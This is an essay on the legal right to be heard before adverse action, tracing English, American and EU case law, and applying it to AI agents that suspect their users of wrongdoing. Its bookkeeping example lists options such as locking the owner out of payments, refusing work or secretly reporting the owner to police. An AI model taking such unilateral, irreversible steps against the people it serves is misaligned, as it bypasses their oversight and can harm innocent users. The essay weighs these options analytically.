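# The Right to Be Heard Before Adverse Action as a Model for AI Agents

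## What the right to be heard is, and why AI agents raise the question

The right to be heard is a rule of fair procedure that many legal systems share. Before taking a step that harms a particular person, a decision-maker must tell that person the case against them and listen to their answer. Lawyers also call the rule *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". In English law, this rule and the rule against biased decision-makers make up natural justice, the common-law duty of fair procedure. The harmful step is called an adverse action, such as dismissing someone, removing their access to an account or reporting them to an authority.

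The English cases go back to 1615, where Craig's *Natural Justice in English Law* starts its history with James Bagg. Bagg was a burgess (a townsman with a stake in the borough and its property) of Plymouth who had insulted successive mayors and threatened to crack the neck of one of them. The borough removed him from his position. Chief Justice Coke ruled for Bagg because rude words were not a sufficient ground for removal and because nobody had warned him or heard his answer. By Coke's reasoning, removing him without a hearing would have been invalid even if the borough had a good ground.

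An AI agent working in a company's accounts or mailbox can come across signs of wrongdoing by the person it works for, and may have the tools to act on them. This raises a similar question of whether the agent should tell that person and hear them out before acting. The judges who made the rule did not have such cases in mind, so it helps to begin with what they did decide.

### The parts of the rule

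The trigger is whatever makes a hearing compulsory. Craig separates whether a decision-maker owes a hearing from what the hearing must contain. Under modern United Kingdom law, a person can claim a hearing if the decision affects a right, an interest or a "legitimate expectation", such as one based on an official promise. The decision must also single somebody out. At common law, an authority that takes away one taxi driver's licence generally owes that driver a hearing, but a minister who makes a rule for every taxi driver in the country generally doesn't owe any of them one.

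English judges applied the rule to clubs, trade unions and insurers as well as to the state. In *Wood v Woad*, a case from the 1870s, a mutual society that insured ships could exclude members for suspicious conduct, and its committee excluded one without hearing him. The court held the exclusion invalid, so he had been a member all along.

The next element is notice, which means telling the person what the decision-maker suspects, on what evidence, and what may follow. In an 1844 case about the Caledonian Society of London, which had expelled a member for menacing language, the court wanted the member to know the charge, be called on to answer it, and be warned of what would happen if he stayed silent. A vague hint that something is wrong would meet none of these requirements.

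The person must then have a chance to reply, but the law does not require them to use it. When the Travellers Club asked a member to explain an offensive pamphlet he had posted, he refused, the club expelled him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the expulsion. Courts have long accepted written hearings where writing is enough to deal with the dispute. Whether the reply is oral or written, the person must be able to answer the case against them. In 1859 a court faulted an Archbishop of Canterbury for deciding a curate's appeal by looking only at the grounds on which the bishop had already acted.

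A reply is of little use if the listener has already decided or stands to gain from one outcome. Strictly speaking, the need for an impartial listener belongs to the rule against bias. Any direct financial interest disqualifies a judge, however small, and for other connections the nineteenth-century courts asked whether there was a real likelihood of bias. In 1852 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed a decision of the Lord Chancellor because he held shares in the company concerned, although nobody alleged that the shares had influenced him.

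The last two parts are a decision with reasons and review of that decision by someone else. The law on these is less uniform. Oxford University Press's *Due process*, a set of case notes for students, includes a 1978 ruling that the British Boxing Board of Control could refuse a man a manager's licence without giving even the gist of its reasons. It also includes a 1993 decision that the Home Secretary must disclose his reasoning when he sets the minimum term of a prisoner serving life. A later review does not automatically excuse the lack of a first hearing. In the 1830s, a bishop made a vicar pay for a curate without hearing him properly. The vicar could appeal to the Archbishop, but the court held that this was not enough, because he had a right to try to prevent the first judgment as well as to attack it afterwards.

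### A demolished house

In the early 1860s a builder named Cooper began to put up a house in Wandsworth, then on the edge of London. An Act of 1855 required anyone starting a building to give the local board of works seven days' notice. If they didn't, the board could pull the building down and charge them for the demolition. Cooper admitted that he had given only five days' notice. The board demolished the half-built house without asking him for an explanation, and he sued the board for trespass.

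The board relied on the statute, which gave it the power to demolish and did not mention a hearing. It also argued that ordering a demolition was not a judicial act, so court procedures did not apply, and that Cooper should have appealed to the Metropolitan Board of Works. The judges in *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863) decided unanimously for Cooper. Chief Justice Erle observed that courts had required hearings for many powers that were no more judicial than this one. Mr Justice Byles said that where a statute does not mention a hearing, "the justice of the common law will supply the omission of the legislature", a line that lawyers still quote.

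So a grant of power that does not mention a hearing may still carry a duty to hold one. The case also shows why a hearing can matter even when the breach is undisputed. Cooper had broken the seven-day rule and did not deny it, but the board still had to consider how he had come to break it and what to do about it, since it was allowed to demolish but not required to. Craig recounts that Erle gave examples of builders who had tried to comply and failed through some mishap, which a hearing would have brought to light.

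### A dismissed chief constable

A century later, Charles Ridge stood to lose his job and his pension. He had served in the Brighton police for about thirty-three years and had been chief constable since 1956. In October 1957, while he was under arrest on a charge of conspiring with some of his officers and others to obstruct the course of justice, the watch committee, the local body in charge of the police, suspended him. After a nineteen-day trial, a jury acquitted him at the end of February 1958 but convicted two of his officers. When sentencing them, the judge criticised Ridge's conduct and leadership. On 6 March Ridge was tried again, for taking a gift of £20. The prosecution offered no evidence and he went free, but the judge made further remarks about him after he had left the dock.

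The watch committee met the next day. It had a transcript of the judge's remarks but none of the trial evidence, and it also considered statements that its own members and the town clerk made at the meeting. It did not invite Ridge. It dismissed him at that meeting under an Act of 1882, which let it dismiss any constable it thought "negligent in the discharge of his duty, or otherwise unfit". He learned of this by letter the same afternoon, and the committee gave its resolutions to the press.

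Ridge did not ask for his job back. Besides dismissing or reinstating him, the committee could have required him to resign, which would have let him keep his pension. He was fourteen months short of the age at which he could have retired voluntarily on a full pension.

In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1963), a majority of the House of Lords held that Ridge's dismissal was void. Lord Reid, in the leading speech, sorted dismissals by the grounds an employer needs. A private employer can end a contract for any reason or none, and owes damages if that breaks the contract. Someone who holds an office "at pleasure" can lose it for no stated reason, so there may be no charge to answer. But the committee could remove Ridge only for negligence or unfitness. When a person can be removed only for cause, the body removing them must tell them what the case against them is and hear their defence.

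The judgment removed an obstacle that had developed since *Cooper*. From the late 1920s, English courts had often looked for a separate duty to "act judicially" before they would require a hearing. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British territories overseas, took this approach in 1950 when it held that a textile dealer in Ceylon had no right to a hearing before he lost his licence. Lord Reid rejected the requirement, which he traced to a misreading of an earlier judgment. He held that a court should infer the duty from the nature of the power and its effect on the person. This matters for applying the rule in new settings, because it means courts look at what a decision does to somebody rather than at the official title of whoever makes it.

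One of the committee's two fallback arguments was that the case was so clear that nothing Ridge said could have helped him. Lord Reid doubted whether that could ever be an excuse, and thought it failed here anyway. Perhaps no reasonable committee would have reinstated Ridge, but a reasonable one might well have let him resign and keep his pension. The argument considered only whether Ridge was guilty, but much of what he stood to gain from a hearing was a milder consequence, and Cooper had been in much the same position.

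The committee also relied on a second meeting, on 18 March, at which it heard Ridge's solicitor and then stood by its decision. Lord Reid called this "a very inadequate substitute for a full rehearing". The committee had neither told the solicitor fully what the charges were nor cancelled the dismissal it had already announced. Three members still changed their minds, so it is hard to be sure what a proper hearing would have produced. Lord Evershed dissented. He thought the situation was an emergency that called for speed, and that the later meeting repaired any defect in the first. The two judges disagreed partly about the facts of the case, but Lord Reid accepted that a body which has acted hastily can put things right if it reconsiders the whole matter afresh after a proper hearing.

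### The rule in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the right to be heard is part of the constitutional guarantee of procedural due process. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states (Heritage Foundation, guide to the Constitution). By 1868, according to Eberle's *Procedural Due Process*, the phrase had come to mean notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. Due process also entitles many public employees to a short hearing before dismissal. In the European Union, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016) gives every person a right to be heard before any individual measure "which would affect him or her adversely", a right to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality,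 and a right to reasons. The article applies only to EU bodies. National authorities must also grant a hearing when they act within the scope of EU law, but this duty comes from a general principle that the EU courts developed, as Craig explains in *Article 41* (2021).

How much a hearing must contain varies in all these systems. FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* describes American procedures as "appropriate to the nature of the case", with cross-examination only in some cases. For England, *Fair's fair* (2026), in the Law Society's Gazette, quotes Lord Bridge's remark in a 1987 case that the rules of natural justice "are not engraved on tablets of stone". What fairness requires depends on the decision-maker, the decision and the framework for making it. An officer of the City of London who faced removal in the 1870s could call witnesses and cross-examine those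 against him. When an official architect had to fix a building line, the House of Lords required only notice and some opportunity to respond. Given this flexibility, a hearing could conceivably consist of only a couple of messages.

### AI agents and the people they serve

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can send an email, change a file or make a payment itself, and it may take many such steps between one human instruction and the next. A chatbot that only answers questions produces text for someone to read and act on.

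An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it acts on. The term comes from the law of agency, where a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts. An agent usually has two principals, an operator and a user. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and decides which tools it has and what it may do with them. The user is the person who works with it. If a travel company puts a booking agent on its website, the company is the operator and the customer is the user. A hotel that emails the agent about a reservation is neither, so the agent should treat the email as information and need not follow any instructions in it.

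An AI agent can come to suspect wrongdoing during ordinary work. An agent that compares documents will eventually find two that disagree, and sometimes the innocent explanations look weak. A request can also look wrong, as when a user asks for an invoice with last year's date on it. Or an email in the inbox may accuse the user of theft, and its author may be an honest employee, a rival, or someone trying to trick the agent into causing trouble. In each case the agent is drawing an inference from the records it can access. It cannot go to a warehouse to see whether the goods arrived, and it generally doesn't know what people agreed by phone.

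None of the cases above places a duty on software. Craig points out that for four centuries the law could assume that individuals made the decisions, alone or within public bodies. He expects courts to spend the coming years working out what being heard means when an algorithm makes the decision. Separate law already covers automated decisions, which software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, but it typically concerns an applicant or customer facing an institution.

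The board of works had authority over Cooper, and the watch committee had authority over Ridge, but an agent that suspects its own user has no authority over that user and takes instructions from them. Its power to harm the user comes from its access, which lets it read their files, hold up their payments and write to other people about them.

### The bookkeeping example

Suppose a firm of a dozen people uses an AI agent to keep its books. The agent matches invoices to bank payments, prepares the payments due each week, and can read and send email through the accounts address. While closing the quarter, it notices that the firm has paid the same round sum every month to a supplier that seems not to exist. The invoices describe the work only as "services". There are no delivery notes or correspondence, the supplier's name is not in the company register, and the address on the invoices belongs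 to a mail-forwarding office. The firm's owner approved every payment.

The owner is also the person the agent serves. The firm is the operator and the owner is the user, but the owner runs the firm, so both sets of instructions come from the owner. The agent has no manager above the owner to turn to.

The ledger looks the same in four different cases. The owner may be taking money out of the business under a false label to cheat the tax authority or an investor. Or the owner, who signs many documents, may be the victim of a fraudster who has been sending false invoices. The supplier could be a self-employed designer who trades under a name that no company register would list. Or the agent may have misread a name on a poor scan.

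With the tools it has, the agent could do any of the following:

- ask the owner who the supplier is and what the firm buys from it;
- carry on, but mark the payments in the books as unexplained, where the next person to read the accounts will see them;
- refuse to prepare the next payment to this supplier, with or without saying why;
- stop work on the books altogether;
- lock the owner out of the payment system, if its permissions stretch that far;
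- tell somebody else connected with the firm, such as a co-owner or the outside accountant;
- write to the bank or the tax authority, or email the police.

The owner can answer a question from the agent in a minute, and asking does little harm if the supplier turns out to be a designer. The agent can release a payment it has held back, though a genuine supplier will have waited for the money. But the agent cannot recall an email to the police once an officer has read it, and the owner may first hear of the suspicion when that officer calls.

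## Why hear a person before acting against them

Judges and scholars give three main reasons for the right to be heard: a hearing makes a correct decision more likely, treats the person with respect, and makes people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. All three usually favor holding a hearing, but in hard cases some may not. If the person is plainly guilty, a hearing may do little to make the decision more accurate. If nobody would ever find out that the decision-maker had skipped the hearing, skipping it may not affect whether people accept the decision.

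### Accuracy

The person under suspicion often knows things that aren't in the records. In the bookkeeping example, the owner knows whether the invoices came from a real designer, and the agent doesn't. Many accusations depend on similar facts, such as why someone acted or whether someone else had agreed to it beforehand.

To explain why a person should be heard first, lawyers usually quote Mr Justice Megarry in *John v Rees* (1970), a case about a quarrel in a local Labour Party. He said that anyone who works in the law has come across plenty of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". He was answering people who think it a waste of time to frame charges and hear answers when the result is obvious. He held that the rules of natural justice apply, at least as a starting point, when an organisation suspends a member as well as when it expels one. His remark is an experienced lawyer's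 impression, and he gave no figures. Lawyers remember the surprising cases, and nobody counts the ones that turned out as expected.

The case of Reilly, a prisoner in Northern Ireland, shows how a person's explanation can change the way a file reads. In 2009 a panel of the Parole Board considered whether to recommend moving him to an open prison. It decided from the papers, without any representations from him, and refused. Among other things, it relied on failed drug tests and on disciplinary findings for attempted assault on staff, damaging prison property, possession of a knife and disobeying orders. His solicitors then explained that the attempted assault was flicking a sock towards an officer, and that the damaged property was a torn bed sheet. They said he had taken the knife from another prisoner to prevent an incident, and had objected to working near heavy machinery because he had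 epilepsy. They also said prescribed medicines might account for the drug tests.

A panel could have disbelieved some of this. But "possession of a knife" covers both a man who carries a weapon and a man who takes one from someone else, and the panel could not tell which he was. The Board refused him a second time. It accepted that "individual adjudications may have explanations", but pointed out that no report writer had recommended a move. Those writers had referred to the disciplinary record and the drug tests, so the Board may have counted the same unexplained entries twice. An AI agent that reads a company's files runs the same risk. A false invoice, its ledger entry and the quarterly summary will all agree, because the entry and the summary are both based on the invoice.

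A hearing also gives a guilty person the chance to lie, and a fluent liar may do better than an honest person who explains things badly. So this reason is strongest when the listener can check at least part of the answer. If the owner says the supplier is a designer, the agent can ask for a contract or a sample of the work.

### Respect

In an eighteenth-century case, Mr Justice Fortescue observed that even God did not pass sentence on Adam before calling on him to make his defence. Mr Justice Byles quoted the remark in *Cooper*, the case of the demolished house. An all-knowing God would learn nothing from Adam's answer, so hearing him could not have made the judgment more accurate. The Australian judge Edelman (2015), in *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?*, reports that natural lawyers also use the story against the legitimacy argument, since God did not need public acceptance.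 Anyone who still thinks Adam should have been heard must think so because of how a hearing treats him.

The United Kingdom's Supreme Court took up this idea in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), which joined Reilly's appeal to those of two other prisoners. One of them, Osborn, had gone back to prison on the day of his release for allegedly missing his curfew. He said the prison had let him out late. The Parole Board refused him an oral hearing because it thought the disputed facts were not central to its decision. The Court of Appeal agreed because it looked mainly at how much a hearing would help settle the issues.

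Lord Reed, who gave the Supreme Court's judgment in favour of all three prisoners, accepted that hearings tend to produce better decisions. But he said that fair procedure also pays "due respect to persons whose rights are significantly affected", and that such people should be able to take part in the decision if they have something relevant to say. He quoted the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who contrasts applying a rule to a person, who has a point of view and can explain themselves, with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Lord Reed added that hearings support the rule of law, because officials who must listen to relevant answers are more likely to stay within the law that governs them.

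The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw had made a fuller version of the argument in *Administrative Due Process: The Quest for a Dignitary Theory* (1981). He wanted courts to consider how a procedure affects the people who go through it as well as whether it gets the right results. He was partly arguing against the United States Supreme Court's test, which weighs the burden of a procedure against the errors it would prevent. On Mashaw's account, people can tell the difference between losing and being treated unfairly, and when they describe unfair treatment they tend to say nobody took them seriously as a person. A benefits office that cuts somebody's income through a process they can neither understand nor influence wrongs them in this way, even if it gets the sum right.

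Mashaw also raised a doubt about his own theory. The feeling that procedure matters regardless of the result may be a delusion, because people who want a better outcome get used to complaining about procedure, which sounds more neutral. Dignity also gives little guidance on how much procedure is enough, since almost any extra step, from a second letter to a full trial, would arguably show a little more respect.

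Edelman quotes a more definite standard from the philosophers David Luban and Alan Donagan, by way of Waldron. Respecting someone's dignity on a serious matter requires at least provisionally treating their account as given in good faith. The listener doesn't have to believe the account in the end. The bookkeeping agent would fail this test if it asked the owner about the supplier after it had already decided to write to the bank, whatever the reply.

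### Legitimacy

Whether people accept decisions more readily after a hearing is a psychological question that researchers can test. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate the value of influencing a decision from the value of being heard. They gave 179 undergraduates a task for which an experimenter set the target. Some students gave their views before the target was set, others gave them only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

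The students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke too late gave lower ratings, but still higher than those who never spoke. A feeling of control over the target explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

A hearing before the decision improved perceived fairness more than one after it. It is more troubling that students who spoke too late to affect anything still thought better of the procedure. An institution could therefore win some acceptance by holding hearings that it means to ignore, which is a reason not to treat people's sense of fairness as proof that a procedure is fair. These students also had not been accused of anything, and being set a target in a laboratory is much less serious than losing a job.

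Later studies support parts of this result. *Action or opportunity* describes a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the chance to speak predicted fairness ratings, but actually speaking did not. That fits the old English rule that a person must have a chance to reply but need not use it. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, however, reports a survey of 157 production workers in which having a voice in budgeting was linked to perceived fairness through the control it gave them. The survey did not confirm that self-expression had any separate value. Surveys are weaker evidence of causes than experiments, but these workers had real budgets at stake.

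The effect also has limits. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996), people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while their view of the institution depends more on whether the procedure is fair. They also concluded that procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome, which is everyone who faces an adverse action. A hearing probably won't make a dismissed employee content with the dismissal, but it may change what they think of the employer.

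A recent experiment bears on Mashaw's doubt about whether people value procedure for itself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two AI hiring systems, eight times each. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and some let rejected applicants appeal to a human. The appeal made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this figure barely changed with the error rate. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have wanted it more from the systems that made more mistakes.

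That suggests job seekers value an appeal partly for its own sake. But the choices were hypothetical and the appeals cost nothing. Wang and colleagues also point out that people may have doubted an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes, and that this doubt could have cancelled out a stronger wish for an appeal.

Legitimacy can't be the whole justification, though, because it gives no reason to act fairly in secret. Edelman imagines a completely secret trial in which the judge discovers that the main prosecution witness is the judge's own spouse. Public acceptance gives the judge no reason to step aside, since nobody outside could ever find out, but Edelman expects that any judge would do so anyway.

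### The objection that a hearing would change nothing

In 1982 AE Dayton Services decided to replace its four van drivers with two van salesmen and a representative. A manager thought only one of the drivers was suitable for the new work. He called one of the others, Mr Polkey, into his office, told him he was redundant and sent him home. Nobody had warned or consulted him. Polkey claimed unfair dismissal. The industrial tribunal criticised the company's behaviour but rejected the claim, because it thought he would have lost his job even if the company had consulted him.

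The House of Lords overturned that approach in *Polkey v AE Dayton Services Ltd* (1987). Under the statute, a dismissal was fair only if the employer had acted reasonably in dismissing the worker. That depended on what the employer knew and did at the time, so it could not make an unfair dismissal fair by proving later that consultation would have made no difference. The tribunal could still consider the likely result when setting compensation, for example by halving the award if there was an even chance that the worker would have lost the job anyway. Lord Mackay left a narrow exception for an employer who could reasonably conclude, from what it knew at the time of dismissal, that consultation would be "utterly useless".

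This answers much of the objection. To know that a hearing would change nothing, a decision-maker has to know what the person would say, and the hearing is how they find out. Feeling certain doesn't help much, because someone who lacks the crucial fact can feel as certain as someone who has it. The Parole Board could not learn whose knife it was by rereading the word "knife" in Reilly's record.

The reply is weaker once a court is reviewing a finished case with all the evidence before it, and here the law is divided. In *Stead*, a 1986 case about a judge who had stopped a barrister from arguing a point, the High Court of Australia said that ordering a new trial would be futile if it would inevitably end the same way. In England, a 2015 statute requires courts reviewing official decisions to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different,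 unless there is an exceptional public interest. But in *Osborn*, Lord Reed had said that if fairness requires an oral hearing, a decision made without one "is unfair and cannot stand". Edelman thinks the statute and *Osborn* are incompatible, because the statute treats a hearing as a means to a correct result, while Lord Reed treated it as something owed to the person.

Edelman gives an extreme example of a hearing that seems futile. A court convicts a man who does not know he is being tried, on evidence that includes television footage, fingerprints, DNA and dozens of witnesses. A second trial would almost certainly end in another conviction, yet Edelman says he must have one. Respect for the man explains this more easily than concern for accuracy does.

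Reilly eventually got his oral hearing in May 2011, and the Board refused to release him. On Lord Reed's view, Reilly should have had the hearing anyway, though someone who cares only about outcomes could call it a waste. The Parole Board's *Oral hearings practice guidance*, written after the judgment, adopts Lord Reed's view and tells Board members that they can no longer refuse a hearing on the ground that it would not materially affect the outcome.

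Courts apply futility rules, such as the one in the 2015 statute, after somebody has already skipped a hearing. The rules don't establish beforehand that an official can fairly skip one. Like Polkey's employer, an AI agent deciding whether to write to the owner's bank has to act on what it knows at the time, and it hasn't yet heard from the owner.

### When the listener is a program

The argument from accuracy applies to an AI agent with little change. The owner's knowledge of the supplier is just as useful whether a person or a program reads the reply. But the reader must also weigh the reply properly, and a program may be bad at that. BFHU's *Do you feel 'judged' by AI?* (2026) describes research on how large language models, the kind of AI behind most agents, decide whether to trust people. The models copied the structure of human judgment but applied it more rigidly, with biases that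 may be harder to detect. If an agent wrongly distrusts people who write in a certain way, asking them to explain themselves will not correct that bias.

Legitimacy is harder to judge because it depends on how people react to being heard by software. The most direct evidence comes from *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). Its first experiment, with 1,710 Americans, used stories about a man named John Smith who loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is refused bail, or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided the case and whether Smith had a hearing. In the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

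Participants rated the algorithm's decisions about 0.47 points lower on average than human judges' decisions. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.30 points across human and algorithmic judges combined. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, gave similar results, with a gap of 0.58 points and a gain of 0.29 from a hearing. So participants gave some weight to a hearing before a machine. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between what a hearing added for humans and for algorithms. But the estimated benefit was larger for human judges in both experiments (roughly 0.47 points against 0.13 in the first, and 0.36 against 0.23 in the second), so it remains possible that machine hearings help less.

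The researchers also looked at why people thought the algorithm was less fair. Doubts about its accuracy and its thoroughness each accounted for more than a quarter of the gap. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a voice accounted for only 2%. These shares rest on strong statistical assumptions. The participants were also judging a stranger's case in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

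Newer studies mostly find that the gap persists. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports that 264 people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, both in procedure and in how they treat people. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) reports that 3,514 people surveyed in eleven European countries saw contact with a human debt collector as fairer and contact with an AI as more efficient. Two of these researchers work for a debt collection company. But in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students thought AI graders were fairer than teachers, apparently because they expected an algorithm to be more transparent.

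*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 7,651 people. Letting a human review the algorithm's recommendation and have the final say seems to have removed the difference in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human barely looked at the case. As with the students who spoke too late in 1990, people can accept a procedure because of a feature that does nothing for them.

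People disagree most about respect. Those who doubt that a machine can show it can cite the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought that adjudication is distinctive because it lets people present proofs and reasoned arguments to the person deciding. As Chen and colleagues note, if a machine cannot respond to reasons, then on Fuller's view automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms. Waldron's idea of treating someone as having a point of view also seems to need a listener who can recognise one. Some evidence suggests that people miss having a human listener. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* links evaluation by algorithm to job satisfaction mainly through a sense of being dehumanised, though it shows only a correlation. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, readers found AI-written therapy text more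 empathetic than a human therapist's, but only until they learned that a machine had written it, perhaps because they then valued the words less.

However, the standard Edelman quotes concerns what the listener does with an account, not what the listener feels. An agent can treat the owner's explanation as possibly honest, look for something that would confirm it, and drop its suspicion if the explanation holds up. A bored official who has never met the person and reads their letter in two minutes may do less, and the law has long accepted written hearings. Experiments on perceived fairness can't settle whether an agent that changes course after a good answer is responding to reasons in Fuller's sense, because that is a philosophical question.

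One can also argue that the respect comes from the people who set up the procedure. If a company decides that its software must ask customers for their side before closing their accounts, the company shows the respect and the software carries out the procedure, much as a printed form can. This argument is convincing where an institution is responsible for what the agent does. It is weaker in the bookkeeping example, where the owner is both operator and user. There, only the people who built the agent could be showing the owner respect, and they have probably never heard of the firm.

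## Hearings before dismissal from a job

Much like the bookkeeping agent, an employer who suspects a worker can ask the worker first, or act and leave the worker to complain afterwards. The main American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), which addresses what a public employer owes someone it can dismiss only for cause. The Court required an exchange short enough to fit into a few emails, so an AI agent could plausibly follow the same steps.

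### A security guard and a bus mechanic

The Cleveland Board of Education hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979. He had written on his application that he had no convictions for felonies, the more serious class of crime in American law. Eleven months later, during a routine check of his employment records, the Board found that he had been convicted of grand larceny, a form of theft, in 1968. In November 1980 its business manager wrote to tell him that he had lost his job for dishonesty on the form, although nobody had asked him about it.

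Loudermill appealed to the city's Civil Service Commission, and a referee heard him in January 1981. He said he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanor, the less serious class of crime. The referee recommended giving him his job back, but the Commission upheld the dismissal. Its written decision reached his lawyers in August, about nine months after he appealed.

Richard Donnelly repaired buses for the Board of Education in Parma, also in Ohio. He failed an eye examination, did not accept an offer to retake it, and lost his job in August 1977. After a long dispute over whether he had appealed in time, the Commission ordered Parma to take him back, but without back pay.

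Both men sued in federal court, arguing that their employers should have let them respond before dismissing them. The trial court threw out both cases, at first because Ohio's statute set a procedure for dismissals and the employers had followed it. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the men had a right to respond before being dismissed, while Justice Rehnquist rejected the right altogether.

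### Why only some employees have the right

To claim due process, Loudermill and Donnelly needed a property interest in their jobs, which had to come from a source outside the Constitution, such as state law. Ohio law gave them one by letting civil servants of their class keep their posts "during good behavior and efficient service" and allowing removal only for listed faults, such as incompetence, dishonesty or neglect of duty. Public employees who can be dismissed for any reason usually have no such interest, and the rule does not cover private employers because the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states. Lord Reid had made a similar distinction in Ridge's case.

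Cleveland argued that Loudermill had no property interest because he had obtained the job by lying. Justice White, writing for the Court, rejected this partly because it assumed that Loudermill had lied, which was in dispute. An AI agent could make the same mistake by reasoning that a dishonest owner doesn't deserve a question, because it would be treating its suspicion as proven without testing it.

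Parma's better argument was that the statute protecting Donnelly's job also set out how to end it, so he may have had a right only to that procedure. This view came from *Arnett v. Kennedy*, a 1974 U.S. Supreme Court case. Wayne Kennedy, a federal employee in Chicago, had said publicly that his regional director, Wendell Verduin, and Verduin's assistant had tried to bribe someone with a $100,000 grant. Verduin himself upheld a charge that Kennedy had said this recklessly and without proof, and dismissed him. Kennedy had been free to see the evidence and reply to it, but had instead demanded a trial-type hearing before an impartial officer.

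The federal statute allowed removal only for good cause, but the same section let the official who ordered the removal decide whether to hold a hearing. Rehnquist, writing for three justices, concluded that Congress had granted a limited right and that an employee who relied on it had to "take the bitter with the sweet". The other six justices rejected that reasoning, but Kennedy still lost because two of them thought a chance to reply before removal was enough when a full hearing would follow, with back pay if he won.

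In *Loudermill*, the Court definitively rejected Rehnquist's view. White wrote that property "cannot be defined by the procedures provided for its deprivation" any more than life or liberty can. A state may decide whether to give its employees job security, but once it does, the Constitution determines the minimum procedure for taking it away. Otherwise a state could promise that nobody would lose a job without cause, and then let a supervisor decide arbitrarily what counted as cause.

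Rehnquist's dissent repeated his argument from *Arnett*. Ohio had granted the job protection and limited the procedure "in one legislative breath", he wrote, and the Court was choosing to enforce only the protection. He also objected to the majority's method of weighing the interests on each side, which it took from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). He called the result "quite unobjectionable" but thought the method gave no guidance for future cases. The Court had required a full trial-type hearing in one earlier case and nothing beyond what the statute already provided in another.

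The second objection is stronger. A personnel manager can't easily predict how a court will weigh interests, and an AI agent doing its own weighing could reach different answers in similar cases. But the steps the Court arrived at in *Loudermill* are definite enough for either to follow.

### The short hearing and the longer one

Before dismissing an employee, the employer must give notice of the charges, orally or in writing, explain its evidence, and then let the employee respond in person or in writing. Lawyers call this exchange a pre-termination hearing, although it need not take place in a hearing room.

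White described the hearing as "an initial check against mistaken decisions". The employer has to determine whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the charges are true and that they support the action it proposes, but it does not have to settle whether the dismissal is right. An employer might have reasonable grounds for only the first belief if, for example, a clerk took a box of pens home and it proposed to dismiss the clerk for it.

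The standard can be this modest because a fuller hearing comes later. Ohio gave dismissed employees a full administrative hearing and then review by the courts, and White said the Court's decision rested partly on these later steps. He also thought the first exchange would burden employers little. Employers also benefit from avoiding mistakes, and if keeping someone at work seems dangerous, they can suspend the person with pay.

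Justice Marshall agreed that the men should have had a chance to respond, but he thought the Court had required too little. When witnesses disagreed, he wanted employees to be able to call their own witnesses and cross-examine the employer's witnesses before their wages stopped. A dismissed worker could wait months for the later hearing, and many states denied unemployment benefits to people dismissed for cause. Marshall might have accepted a wait of a few days for that hearing, but the Court had accepted a wait of nine months.

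Justice Brennan also thought that an employee who disputes the facts might need more than a chance to argue, such as a chance to produce records or confront an accuser. The majority held that Loudermill had shown only that his case took nine months, and that a delay of that length was not unconstitutional by itself. Brennan would have sent the question of delay back for more evidence. He pointed out that Ohio's statute called for a hearing within thirty days, and that no state's statute allowed a delay as long as Loudermill's.

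Donnelly's case supports Marshall's position, because Donnelly won at the later hearing but still lost his wages for the months in between. A short first hearing is easier to defend when the second comes quickly and can restore what the person lost.

### What a reply can change

An employee's reply can correct the employer's understanding of the facts. Nobody disputed the record in Parma's file that Donnelly had failed an eye examination, but the examination was for driving school buses, and his job was to repair them. White thought an earlier hearing might have avoided an error, since the Commission later reinstated Donnelly. But the Court did not have the Commission's reasons, so it isn't certain that he got his job back because he didn't drive the buses.

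An employee's reply can also affect what the employer decides to do when its facts are right. The Commission had upheld Loudermill's dismissal, so the Court could not say that it was a mistake. But the Board did not have to dismiss him, and White thought that a fully informed employer might have kept him on. Loudermill's explanation was plausible, because his sentence for the larceny had been a fine and a suspended six-month prison term. The Board conceded that his work was fully satisfactory, and Ohio's rules did not let it discipline him for such an old conviction. Its whole case was that he had lied, but the false answer on the form could not show what he believed when he wrote it.

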